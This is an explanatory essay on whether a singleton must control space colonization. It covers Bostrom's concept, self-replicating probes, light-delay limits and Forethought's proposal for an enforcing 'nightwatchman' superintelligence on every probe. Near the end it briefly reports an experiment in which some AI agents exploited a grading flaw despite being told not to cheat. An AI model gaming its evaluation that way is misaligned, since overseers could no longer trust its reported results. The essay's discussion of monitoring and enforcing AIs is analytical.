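# Must a singleton control space colonization?

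## What a singleton is and why distance matters to it

In writing about humanity's long-term future, a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered the term in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a way of comparing possible futures. He took it from set theory, where it means a set with one member. If a single authority rules Earth by the time people can settle other planets and star systems, it will have to decide whether to rule the settlers too. Some writers argue that it must rule them, even if it does almost nothing else.

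In Bostrom's definition, the agency has two powers. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It does not need to use these powers, so an agency that could tax everyone but never does would still qualify. A council that claims authority over the whole world but could not stop a determined rebel would not qualify, because it lacks the first power.

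World government is only one way to meet this definition. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, if it were strong enough that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also counts cases with no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures come to hold the same basic values, the cultures and their shared values together make up the single agency. Bostrom also imagines a moral code that tells its followers to favor one another and might spread until everyone follows it. Once enough people have adopted the code and can check on one another well enough, everybody else gains by joining, and the code enforces itself. If it is also detailed enough to steer world society toward common goals, the result is a singleton.

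The notion is broad enough to cover both a dictator and a widely shared ethic. On Bostrom's account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that many independent powers might be unable to solve. A singleton can be good, bad or neutral, and it can contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one.

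### Why a world government might not qualify

Bostrom remarks that even a government of the whole Earth would fail the definition if alien civilizations, or colonies in space that were independent of it, lay "within reach of Earth". This follows from the first of the two powers. Suppose a world government with no rival on the planet allows a group to leave for another star. For generations the colony is too small to matter, but eventually it has its own industry, its own weapons and perhaps colonies of its own, and the government on Earth cannot stop it from building whatever it likes. The government is then no longer a singleton, even though nobody has overthrown it or broken its laws, because it can no longer prevent every outside threat to its supremacy.

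Much depends on the words "independent" and "within reach". A Mars base that would fail without spare parts from Earth is hardly independent, because a world government could control it by controlling the supply ships. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe at once, provided they are too far apart to affect one another, so a colony beyond all contact would leave Earth's singleton intact. The difficult colonies are those too distant to govern but close enough to do harm, and Bostrom does not try to work out how far away those are in his short note.

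This problem arises even for a minimal singleton, which uses its supreme power for only a few functions. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) wrote that a singleton could be "a rather minimalist structure", and his later note describes a superintelligence that people would hardly notice, which maintains a few background conditions such as security. The national version of the idea is Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends against outsiders. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, adapts the idea to space with a very short code that requires settlers to respect property rights and forbids them to destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. Even with so few functions, the agency must be able to defeat any challenger.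 Bostrom's version can let people experiment freely because it would "retain the capacity to intervene at a later stage" if something turned malignant. Once settlers are out of reach, it can no longer intervene, so it can't safely be so permissive.

### Self-replicating probes

Settlement of other stars would probably begin with uncrewed spacecraft. The literature focuses mainly on self-replicating probes, which would build copies of themselves from material at their destination. Many writers call them von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who supplied the theory. In one of his schemes, a machine follows a coded description of itself to build a new machine, then copies the description and attaches the copy to the new machine. Nobody has built a probe of this kind. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) lists settling the universe among the technology's possible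 uses, along with exploration and building infrastructure in space.

*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas 1980) gives an early engineering sketch. The craft weighs more than 10 million tonnes, nearly all of it fuel, and reaches Barnard's star, one of the Sun's nearest neighbors, in about 50 years. There it orbits a moon of a giant planet and lands a 443-tonne package, which builds an automated factory over 500 years. The factory then makes one new probe every 500 years, with fuel mined from the planet's atmosphere.

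One probe every five centuries is slow, but the rate depends on how large the factory grows before it starts launching. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, lets it grow much larger. Earth sends probes to the 10 to 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and each probe builds a factory that launches 1,000 to 10,000 more. There are roughly 15,000 stars within 100 light-years, so even ten of these factories could send a probe to every one. Each new wave of probes builds factories that do the same for stars farther out.

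If each hop covers a distance *h*, the probes fly at speed *v*, and a new outpost needs time *T* before it launches its own probes, then the frontier advances at *h* / (*T* + *h*/*v*). Barlow assumes hops of 100 light-years, probes at one hundredth of the speed of light, and 1,000 years of building. Each hop then takes 11,000 years, 10,000 of them in flight, so the frontier moves at ten elevenths of the probes' speed and crosses the galaxy in about 10 million years. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) gives a range of 4 million to 300 million years for earlier estimates. All of these times are much shorter than the galaxy's age of around 10 billion years.

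Barlow's outposts have no human population, but the same machinery could prepare a place for people. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, expects probes to travel ahead of slower crewed ships and build large orbiting habitats for the passengers. An outpost of machines alone could also be an independent settlement if no outside authority could command or stop it.

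Ellery points out that later generations of probes cost the sending civilization nothing, and that the spread continues as long as probes copy themselves faster than they fail. This matters to a singleton because the number of launches from its own solar system doesn't determine how many settlements there will eventually be. A government that stopped 99 launches out of 100 might still find, in the very long run, a galaxy full of settlements it never approved.

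Such runaway growth is at least partly a design choice. Ellery proposes a built-in limit on the number of generations and error-correcting codes to keep copies from drifting from the original design. Barlow's outposts report back to the ones that launched them, and every 100 years the first ring asks Earth whether to continue. If 1,000 years pass without a yes, the project shuts down. These safeguards would work for a sender who wants to keep control, but a group that launched to escape control would have good reason to leave them out. Freitas's original description, in which each probe becomes "an independent agent", fits such a group rather well.

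### Three scales of settlement

No order, warning or request for help can travel faster than light. Light delay, the time light needs to cross a given distance, therefore limits how soon any authority can learn of an event and how soon its answer can arrive.

| Distance | Signal, one way | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Earth to Mars | 4 to 24 minutes | 8 to 48 minutes |
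| Earth to Neptune, in the outer solar system | about 4 hours | about 8 hours |
| Earth to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
| Across the Milky Way | about 100,000 years | about 200,000 years |
| Earth to the Andromeda galaxy | about 2.5 million years | about 5 million years |

The gap between Neptune and the nearest star is enormous. Voyager 1, the most distant object people have launched, reached one light-day from Earth in November 2026 (Gohd 2026, *1 light-day from Earth!*), after 49 years of flight. The nearest star is some 1,500 times farther away. Ships are also much slower than signals. A craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, which is faster than Barlow assumes, takes ten times as long as a message over the same route.

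Inside the solar system, communication delay is a nuisance that changes how authority works. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* argues that a Mars settlement could not wait for Earth to decide every operational question, since an airlock failure would be over before the first reply arrived, and that jurisdiction "begins to decay with distance". It also claims that no single capital could govern across such delays in any ordinary sense. That seems too strong for Mars. Britain ruled an overseas empire when messages took months to cross an ocean. A government on Earth would hear of a rebellion on Mars within half an hour and could have ships there within a year or so. Delays of this length rule out close supervision but still allow enforcement.

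Interstellar distances make it hard for a singleton to enforce its rules. If a colony 20 light-years away, at the edge of Barlow's first ring, began to build something forbidden, Earth would find out 20 years later. A force that left the same day at a tenth of light speed would arrive 200 years after that, giving the colony 220 years to prepare. Barlow's probes can take instructions over such distances only because their makers designed them to request instructions. The difficulty depends largely on the kind of singleton. A dictatorship has to send orders and ships to its colonies, whereas a shared moral code would travel with the settlers and need no central government, provided they kept believing in it for thousands of years.

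Forethought argues that if an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, neighboring galaxies might need millions of years to learn of the attack and prepare a response, and each would be tempted to leave the response to the others. It concludes that no system of government can work at this scale by watching for crimes and punishing them afterward. The expansion of the universe makes control harder still. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, models probes that spread from galaxy to galaxy, and finds that a wave of constant speed makes less and less progress as the space between galaxies stretches. A signal sent now will never reach places beyond what astronomers call a cosmological horizon, so at that distance Bostrom's picture of separate singletons with no contact between them would be literally true.

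Writers on this subject answer the problem of distance in four ways. Forethought would control expansion from the start by requiring every probe that leaves the solar system to carry a superintelligence that enforces the short universal code in the settlement it founds. Others would hold expansion back. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman anticipated this view. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), they thought that advanced civilizations might avoid self-replicating probes because of the danger to the galaxy. A third, libertarian answer would leave settlers free to found and govern their own societies as they like, which Forethought calls "galactic anarchy". Still others would rely on agreements among several powers with no ruler above them, much as The Space Review imagines Earth, the Moon and Mars tied together by common technical standards,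 contracts and rescue obligations.

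## The case for controlling expansion from the start

Forethought's proposal to put an enforcer on every probe rests on a more general argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A settlement beyond Earth can become self-sufficient.
2. Nobody can recall a distant settlement, or punish it, in time to prevent harm.
3. Some of what such a settlement might do would harm others.
4. Therefore, whoever wants to prevent those harms must have control in place before the settlers leave.

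Mars is the nearest test of the first premise. *Can a Referendum Solve Problems of Shared Sovereignty on Mars?* (2025) predicts that early settlers will depend on Earth for infrastructure, expertise and government. As the settlers grow in number and build their own industry, they will depend on Earth less and may reject its authority, as resource-rich colonies on Earth often resisted their rulers. Investment and political autonomy could still keep Mars cooperative, and the paper cites Scotland's devolved government as a model between subordination and independence. A self-replicating probe would not need this gradual growth to become independent of Earth's supplies, because it must already be able to use local material to copy itself.

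The second premise rests mostly on light delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that since no spacecraft can outrun light, a first mover could begin settling before anyone else could intercept it. It also estimates that the minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun gives off in a minute. Other writers treat the matter as open. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) points out that essentially all political philosophy has concerned one planet at most, and raises the question of whether political union between stars is as hopeless as one might expect. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, would judge any model of interstellar rule by its technical capability, political feasibility and long-term sustainability. He thinks new space treaties are unlikely to succeed, and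 he wants people to discuss interstellar rule before anyone intentionally launches an interstellar craft.

The argument may not require control to be in place before the settlers leave. The doctoral student Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, notes that the first interstellar ships will be slow, so later ones could catch up with them. A ship travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light takes 420 years to reach the nearest star, and one that left 300 years later at a tenth of light speed would get there first. Stone thinks the later travellers could probably bring the first settlers under a common government, but he dislikes the idea, partly because a settled star system might be able to resist.

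In support of the third premise, Forethought names three harms that a single rogue star system could impose on everyone else: a wasteful race for resources, a universe-scale hazard (an event begun in one place that could destroy settlements everywhere it can reach), and suffering on a vast scale. One such hazard, vacuum decay, is a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy all matter it met. *Destroying the universe* concludes that if anyone could trigger it deliberately, a fully laissez-faire approach to settlement would be unwise. The premise looks weaker if advanced societies tend to arrive at the same moral views. Stone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, counts such agreement among the best reasons for being less alarmed, since these societies would all need to agree only that nobody should risk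 destroying everything.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if control that travels with the settlers lasts as long as the settlement and does less damage than it prevents. The premises also don't establish that a single authority must hold that control. The main disputes about space settlement challenge different parts of the argument.

| Dispute | What it challenges |
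|---|---|
| Would an uncontrolled race waste the resources of space? | Premise 3, where it rests on racing |
| Could one settlement destroy all the others? | Premise 3, where it rests on universe-scale hazards |
| Could settlements defend themselves? | Premise 3, where it rests on conquest (though strong defenses would support premise 2) |
| Can one authority hold across light-years? | Premise 2, and the assumption that control lasts after launch |
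| Should settlers be free to govern themselves? | The assumption that control does less damage than it prevents |
| Could several powers reach agreements instead? | The assumption that a single authority must hold control |
| Should expansion wait? | The assumption that good enough control will be ready |
| How soon will interstellar launches be cheap? | The urgency of the conclusion |
| Are other civilizations expanding too? | The assumption that controlling our own settlers is enough |

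### Where the argument came from

The earliest form of the argument was mainly about evolution. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) lists a colonization race among the slow ways humanity could lose its future. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled such a race, won by those who use all their resources to send out more probes. Bostrom warned that the race might be impossible to halt once it began, and that the only feasible remedy might be to "prevent these chains of events from ever starting to unwind".

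*The Future of Human Evolution*, which Bostrom published two years later, gives the full reasoning. Suppose that minds can run on computers and copy themselves at will. Their numbers can then grow exponentially, while their territory grows only polynomially even if they spread at the speed of light, so they will eventually compete for resources however large the universe is. Minds that spend some of their resources on art, play or friendship lose ground to minds that spend everything on growth, and the winners might not even be conscious. A government could tax the growth-only minds and subsidize the others, but its economy would then fall behind those of less scrupulous neighbors, and selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level". Only a singleton, which has no neighbors, could keep such a policy going, and an independent settlement would be a neighbor. Bostrom argues only that nobody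 has good grounds for confidence that evolution won't take this course.

He also saw the difficulty about distance, and called it "at root a technical problem". His solution is to give every colonizer a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including a law that all the colonizer's offspring must share that desire. Checks on each new generation would become stricter as technology improved, so the chance of defection would approach zero. The singleton could postpone large-scale colonization until it had the means to do this. The method puts control in place before launch by shaping what settlers want, which is easier to imagine for machines than for people.

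In the note that defined the singleton, Bostrom listed the coordination problems that a good singleton would solve. They are a colonization race that burns up the cosmic commons (the unclaimed matter and energy of the universe), arms races, extreme inequality when one group gains a decisive technological lead, and evolution toward a future that nobody would want. If a singleton solved these problems on Earth but then let settlers go their own way, arms races and evolutionary competition could start again between settlements.

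Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the idea of a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, explains that a set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if a wise singleton, meaning one that is patient and alert to existential risks, could use them to take over much of the accessible universe. The threshold appears to be low, since current human intelligence would be enough, and so would some sets of skills strong in only a few narrow areas. According to the guide, the resources gained would support at least 10^85 computational operations, the equivalent of 10^58 emulated human lives.

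If the threshold is that low, humanity mainly lacks unity and patience, and a singleton could take a long time to get its controls right. A low threshold should also worry a singleton that has lost control of a settlement, because the settlers might face no opponents either and could spread very far without being especially clever.

### Three fears and the powers they call for

Writers who want early control fear three different things, and each calls for a different power.

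A settlement might escape the singleton's authority. That would threaten the singleton's supremacy, whatever the colonists did with their freedom. To prevent it, the singleton needs to control launches by deciding who may leave, with what equipment and on what terms. It can do this from home, without knowing anything about life in other star systems, and it can turn away anyone it would be unable to control later.

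Competition might also start again. To prevent this, the singleton needs to control onward launches from each settlement, because settlers who stay in one star system can't join a race for the others, however ruthless their economy is. Something like a customs post in every settled system would be enough, and it would need to inspect only what leaves. Launch controls wouldn't fully address Bostrom's fear that competition will eliminate everything worthwhile, because that could also happen within a single system, where preventing it would take local taxes and subsidies.

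A settlement might threaten everyone else. Controlling onward launches would stop invasion fleets and hostile probes, but a settlement could trigger vacuum decay without launching anything. To prevent that, the singleton needs to control activities inside the settlement, including those in its laboratories and power stations.

Treating the three fears as one makes the case for intrusive control look stronger than it is. Fear of a race alone gives no reason to monitor laboratories on distant planets. Launch permits issued on Earth would do little to prevent vacuum decay unless they required ships to carry something that would still enforce the rules thousands of years later. Forethought's proposal combines all three powers.

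### Stone's six requirements

Stone sets out what it would take to prevent universe-scale hazards, which he calls "galactic x-risks", along with suffering on an astronomical scale. A governance system would have to meet six requirements:

1. It can spread ahead of human civilization, or at least together with it, throughout the part of the universe that people can affect.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
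3. It knows every potential route to a universe-scale hazard or to astronomical suffering.
4. It can observe any activity that bears on those routes.
5. It has the power, or access to the power, to stop anyone from starting down them.
6. It can identify emerging alien civilizations and join or work with them, so that it continues to meet the other requirements.

Stone says the third, fourth and fifth requirements "basically describe God". He concludes that people might have to create a godlike being, or at least a superintelligence, before settling other stars.

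The third requirement is the hardest to meet because it calls for a complete list of dangers, including those that depend on undiscovered physics. Stone assumes that his own list covers fewer than half of them. Forethought would send every enforcer an update whenever someone found a new way to destroy the universe. That works if the discoverer reports it, but a settlement that kept its discovery secret would have a long head start, since updates travel no faster than light. The local enforcer would therefore have to understand physics at least as well as the settlers it watched. This is a reason to wait until science is nearly complete before sending anyone, and Forethought suggests that such a delay may be desirable.

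The requirements are demanding partly because Stone wants certainty. If a hazard could end everything, even a small chance in each star system adds up across many systems and billions of years. A singleton concerned only with preventing racing could tolerate some failures, since a few cheats would waste some resources but leave the rest of the universe intact.

### Suffering behind strong defenses

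According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, star systems appear to be defense-dominant, meaning that defending takes fewer resources than attacking when the two sides are equally matched. Settlements would then have little to fear from one another, which seems to reduce the need for a common authority. But Forethought points out that the same defenses would protect a regime that mistreated its own inhabitants. A cruel or misguided civilization could create suffering many orders of magnitude worse than that of factory farming, which kills more than 70 billion chickens a year, and the rest of the universe might be unable to stop it.

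Forethought suggests that its enforcers might switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted out of contact and can no longer race or endanger one another, but it concedes that this would leave suffering within those galaxies unchecked. If nobody can break into a settlement later, outsiders can protect its future inhabitants only by acting before the founders arrive.

This is a moral argument, so a singleton that cares only about its own security has no reason to act on it. People who agree that nobody should be allowed to destroy the universe may still disagree about which minds can suffer and how much suffering is intolerable. Stone does link the argument to security, because he thinks the most likely motive for deliberately starting a universe-scale hazard is a wish to end suffering across a galaxy. He even considers leaving a back door in the governance system that would allow such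 destruction if the system failed to prevent that suffering.

A singleton could itself cause the suffering. Bostrom notes that when an ordinary state goes bad, other states may overtake it or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. None of these remedies is available under a bad singleton, and an independent settlement might be the only refuge. The strength of the suffering argument therefore depends on whether a singleton is less likely to go bad than at least one of many free settlements, and on how much worse its failure would be.

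### Whether such a singleton is still minimal

Even the single function of preventing settlers from doing grave harm may take so much surveillance that the singleton is no longer minimal. Forethought accepts that the surveillance would probably be "fairly extensive". Its enforcer has to notice attempts to build superweapons, send out spacecraft or disable the enforcer itself, and it might have to monitor every large industrial facility in each star system. It would probably also have to audit how people use their computers. The ban on suffering makes these audits especially invasive, because if a computer can host a mind that suffers, there may be no factory or launch site to reveal the crime.

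In a 2026 essay, Stone considers a lighter method, capping each settlement's resources. For example, if starting a hazard takes at least a star's worth of energy, the enforcer only has to ensure that no settlement controls that much. But several settlements could pool their resources, so the enforcer would probably have to oversee their communications and draw their borders, which Stone finds "in deep tension with free will". A cap also wouldn't prevent hazards that need little energy.

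Defenders reply that a singleton can watch a great deal and forbid very little, as airport security examines every bag but confiscates few things. Forethought would let settlers govern themselves however they wished outside the short code. It would also match the monitoring to the danger, accepting that some people might evade taxes undetected but allowing nobody to trigger vacuum decay. Stone quotes Jacob Watts's suggestion of a monitor that instantly deletes irrelevant information, has little power of its own and only alerts others.

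The reply works as a point of definition but is weaker as reassurance. A system that can inspect every factory and overpower every settlement could enforce a long code as easily as a short one, and the settlers could not resist if the code grew. Forethought would not trust any present government with this power. It hopes for future AI systems that provably enforce only the short code, and if such strong guarantees are impossible, it would probably oppose its own proposal.

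## An enforcing AI on board every probe

On 26 August 2026, Forethought published its design for control that travels with the settlers. Each probe would carry a superintelligence, called a nightwatchman, to enforce the short code on property, universe-scale hazards and extreme suffering.

The idea comes from a passing remark in the space governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement suggested putting a nightwatchman on every probe as one way to stop colonies from seizing resources that belonged to others. Forethought adopted the idea and gave the nightwatchman a broader role. Forethought also credits Avi Parrack, who had argued in an online comment that a strong science of intelligence might let people build a system that is highly capable "yet verifiably restrained".

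This arrangement has no capital, and each star system would have its own nightwatchman, which could act without waiting for orders. The nightwatchmen would probably still count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense, since copies of one AI following one code could form a single agency, as could followers of a shared moral code. To deal with distance, Bostrom proposed giving colonizers a built-in desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. Forethought's scheme would instead send a police force with the settlers without changing their desires, which makes it easier to apply to humans.

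### Why the enforcer has to be there from the start

Empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, according to Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites. That was roughly how long a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to the nearest star takes 17 times as long, and so does the reply. Nobody knows how quickly authority weakens as the delay grows, but Forethought concludes that the enforcer must be in the same star system as the people it watches.

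A local enforcer that acted only after a crime would be too late for the worst cases, such as vacuum decay, which would destroy the enforcer along with the criminal. Forethought adds that even a tiny chance of disaster in each system makes some disasters "a statistical inevitability" across billions of galaxies of slowly diverging settlements. If one system in a million went wrong, a galaxy with 10 billion settled systems would contain 10,000 bad ones.

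Forethought exempts universe-scale hazards from this claim because physics may rule them out, in which case no number of settlements would make one happen. For suffering confined to one system, 10,000 failures would be terrible but would affect only a millionth of the galaxy. The number of settlements is the strongest argument for a nightwatchman everywhere if a universe-scale hazard turns out to be possible, because then a single failure could harm everybody.

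Requiring a nightwatchman on every probe is slightly stricter than necessary, as Forethought admits, because a very slow probe, or one that can't replicate itself, poses no threat. A slow probe that can replicate is harmless only if somebody overtakes it before it builds faster ones. Nightwatchmen need to be in place by the launch of the first probe that could win a space race if it started one, or that is advanced enough to trigger a universe-scale hazard. Nobody knows what capabilities that would take.

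Sending the nightwatchman afterward is risky because the settlers might outrun or overpower it. Suppose a rogue probe leaves at 90% of the speed of light for a star 20 light-years away, and a nightwatchman follows five years later at 99%. The rogue probe arrives after 22 years and the nightwatchman about three years after that. In three years, self-replicating machines might build defenses or launch more probes. If both craft flew at the same speed, the nightwatchman would reach every star five years after the rogue probe.

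### From launch to the first daughter probe

Suppose a group wants to settle the same star, but under Forethought's rules. The authorities in the solar system let the probe leave only with a nightwatchman on board, whose design and code humanity has already debated at length. The probe travels at half the speed of light and arrives in year 40.

At first the nightwatchman has no opponents, because the system contains only rock, gas and whatever came on the probe. Its main task is to keep what Forethought calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to defeat any opponent in the settlement. As factories multiply, the nightwatchman tracks what they make. When the settlers build a superintelligence in year 60 to run their economy, the nightwatchman checks that the new AI either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.

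Forethought does not explain how the nightwatchman would stay ahead of a fast-growing settlement. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an earlier proposal for a similar AI on Earth, suggests that the AI would keep improving itself, perhaps with resources it earned by taking part in the economy. As it improved, it could also permit more capable AIs around it.

In year 70 a message arrives from Earth, where 20 years earlier physicists found a new way to trigger vacuum decay. The nightwatchman adds the necessary equipment to the list of things it looks for, and in year 75 it finds a faction assembling some. Forethought's sketch also leaves out what happens next. In the Earth proposal, the AI would tell a government about to invade a neighbor that the attack will fail. If the government went ahead, the AI would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. A nightwatchman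 could treat the faction the same way.

By year 100 the settlers are ready to send their first daughter probe to a star 10 light-years farther on. The nightwatchman blocks the launch unless the probe carries a copy of it. It also checks that nobody else owns the destination and that the launch obeys any rules against wasteful racing. The settlers had planned to spend a large part of their star's output on reaching 99% of the speed of light, but the racing rules force them to launch a slower probe. When the probe arrives, the copy starts the same work in the new system.

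By then the settlers might have founded a monarchy, abolished money or split into a thousand republics, and the nightwatchman would have had no authority over any of it. The story avoids trouble partly because nobody tampers with the nightwatchman during the voyage. Human settlers would share a ship with it for 40 years, so it would need its advantage over them from launch.

### Contracts, taxes and new rules

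Forethought would let the nightwatchmen do some things that settlers might welcome, such as enforcing contracts for those who want it. In its example, Earl on Earth agrees to spend some of his resources on hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, because Andy in the Andromeda galaxy values it. In return, Andy agrees to run copies of Earl's mind. From a distance, a computer producing hedonium might look exactly like one running copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl finds out more than 2 million years later, after keeping his side of the bargain all that time. With a nightwatchman at each end to check and enforce the contract, both could trade safely.

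Forethought is less sure about having the nightwatchmen collect taxes for public goods such as scientific research, defense against aliens, or resources set aside for moral purposes. A nightwatchman that taxed people for research would do more than Nozick's minimal state does. Settlers who accepted the ban on vacuum decay might well object to paying for goals they don't share.

Legitimate authorities could also change the code, for example by a universal vote to add a prohibition. Forethought leaves open who would vote and how. Votes from the far side of the galaxy could take up to 100,000 years to arrive, and the result could take as long to travel back, so neighboring regions might live under different rules for millennia. Eventually the expansion of the universe would cut off distant settlements from any updates. Forethought expects few new hazards to be discovered later, because science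 in the solar system will probably have found most of them before colonization begins. The update channel is also an obvious target, since a faction that could forge a vote could change the code without having to fight the nightwatchman.

### The drawbacks and Forethought's replies

Forethought describes its scheme as a lock-in event because once the nightwatchmen have spread, nobody may be able to undo a bad decision about them. A code that is too broad and too hard to change could stop moral and social progress, while rogue settlers will get around or rewrite one that is too narrow or too easy to change. In issue 472 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark compared the nightwatchman to an eternal government and told readers who hate big government that they would "really hate" this one. He thinks too narrow a code would end with people overthrowing it.

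Forethought replies that people should fix the final code, if there ever is one, only after careful reflection. It also argues that other schemes would lock in far more. One would convert the reachable universe into hedonium and give up on diversity, while another would let a very wise AI make every important decision in each star system. Forethought thinks its own scheme may come close to the least lock-in that could still avert catastrophe. The nightwatchman looks somewhat better in this comparison than it should, because both rivals are much more controlling. Leaving settlers alone would impose no code, although it might lock in whatever the fastest settlers wanted.

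The Earth proposal handles lock-in differently. Its AI would be a temporary peacekeeper that the major powers could amend or retire by consensus, and its rules would avoid naming particular countries in case those countries later ceased to matter. Amending or retiring the AI would be easier on one planet. An order to retire nightwatchmen spread across 1,000 light-years would take 1,000 years to reach the last of them, and any that missed it would keep enforcing the old code.

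If all the nightwatchmen were identical, a single bug would affect every settlement at once, and each flawed nightwatchman would already be stronger than the people around it. Different designs enforcing the same code would avoid a universal failure, but more designs mean more chances that one of them is faulty.

Suppose each nightwatchman design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, independently of the others. With one design everywhere, there is a 1% chance that every settlement has a faulty nightwatchman and a 99% chance that none does. With 100 designs, the chance that at least one is faulty rises to 63%, while the chance that all are faulty becomes negligible. Either way, on average 1% of settlements have a faulty nightwatchman. Identical nightwatchmen are better against vacuum decay, where one failure may be enough to lose everything. Varied designs are safer if the main fear is that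 nightwatchmen will oppress the people they guard, because some settlements would remain free.

The Earth proposal includes a middle way, in which several AIs with different roles check one another, or an American and a Chinese AI each oversee the other side. In space, every settlement could have two independently designed AIs, each able to stop a forbidden experiment, so the experiment would go ahead only if both failed. The proposal doesn't settle what happens when two such AIs disagree, which would matter a great deal with two superintelligences in one star system.

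The scheme would also reduce people's privacy and self-rule. Forethought notes its resemblance to Bostrom's "freedom tags", a hypothetical device for monitoring every individual in a world where anyone might cause a catastrophe, but hopes that only large-scale industrial technology will need watching. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted out of contact. On plausible theories of the universe's future, Forethought says, most people might live in this later "twilight", so surveillance would affect only a small fraction of lives. The fraction would be smaller still if civilization first lay dormant for billions of years.

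But if most lives come after that point, the ban on astronomical suffering would protect only the minority who live before it. And because stars in the same galaxy don't drift apart as galaxies do, one reckless settlement could still destroy its whole galaxy.

Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the AI's remit is narrow. Those guarantees would come from software whose behavior people can prove mathematically, with backups and error correction to keep each copy intact. Forethought wants failures to be so rare that the expected number over the whole future is far below one.

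### Less powerful, less divergent or less numerous

Stone's 2026 essay on universe-scale hazards covers a wider range of remedies. He reasons that such hazards become inevitable when space contains many powerful actors, whether civilizations or single AIs, that develop in different directions. A remedy can therefore make settlers fewer, less powerful or less divergent. He also wants a remedy to leave most of the universe's resources available for good ends, avoid creating suffering, and let people go on choosing their own goals. The table compares his main options with the nightwatchman.

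| Remedy | Effect on settlers | What they could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on resources, with an enforcer | Less powerful | Almost everything below the cap |
| A cap that neighbors enforce together | Less powerful | Almost everything below the cap, with no ruler above them |
| The same AI running every system | Less divergent | Very little |
| Harvesting without inhabitants | Less numerous | Nothing, since nobody lives there |
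| A nightwatchman on every probe | Less powerful than their guard | Anything outside the code |

Under a resource cap, only the enforcer could legally hold enough to trigger a hazard, so it could easily defeat a settlement that grew too large. It would have to spread out its forces to respond quickly, yet keep enough together to win. Stone also worries that the enforcer might become corrupt, change its goals or trigger a hazard itself. A nightwatchman is already in every system, so it avoids the problem of where to station forces, but it shares the other risks.

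Settlements could instead agree to act together against anyone who exceeded the cap. Each would have a reason to take part, to avoid both destruction and domination by a neighbor. But a few could decide that the cap was foolish and combine their resources. Stone thinks this would probably happen often among billions of civilizations.

Sending the same AI to run every star system would deal with divergence directly. A central authority could send out news of hazards and improvements in moral theory, but it would then be a single point of failure. Stone notes that uniformity could help or hurt, because the chance that anyone triggers a hazard would be very close to either 0 or 1. A nightwatchman scheme with identical copies has the same all-or-nothing risk, but it leaves the settlers free to differ.

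However, probes that run the same software may not behave the same way. Clark describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents, all running the same model, to work on 71 mathematics problems and forbade them to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the grading system, and word of it spread. Nine percent of the agents exploited the flaw, another 5% joined in after hesitating, 24% refused and raised the alarm, and the rest never found out about it. The builders of a nightwatchman would try to engineer identical behavior, which DeepMind had not done with these agents. But the result suggests that copies of one AI can act differently in different circumstances, and circumstances would vary far more between star systems than they did between these agents.

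The remaining option is to have fewer independent settlers. Machines could gather energy from other stars, or use it there to generate happiness, with no people present and no AI free to pursue its own goals. This would remove the settlers who might cause trouble, but the machines would still need to be as trustworthy as a nightwatchman, and nobody would be there to notice if they weren't. People could also live in virtual worlds where they couldn't affect anything outside. Stone thinks there may be an ideal number of independent colonies, large enough to survive local disasters and small enough to coordinate, though nobody knows enough to calculate it.

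Stone declines to pick a favorite because he doesn't want to help lock in any goal. He also expects any plan made now to be very bad, and thinks that if people could make a superintelligence that shared their aims, it would replace the plan. That is a reason to treat Forethought's design as a sketch too, and so is its long list of open questions.

### Enlarging people's resources tenfold at a time

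A reader who commented on the proposal would rather experiment within the solar system first. Society would multiply each person's resources by ten, see what went wrong, and repeat, instead of immediately giving everyone a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. The commenter estimates that after two such steps, about seven more would bring people to their share of a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing much of its output.

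Measuring by energy gives more steps. The Sun emits about 4 × 10^26 watts, or 4 × 10^16 for each of 10 billion people, while people today use around 2,400 watts each on average. Growing from today's use to the Sun's full output would take about 13 tenfold steps. That gives society more chances to learn while everything is still within a few hours' signal time of Earth, close enough for someone to step in.

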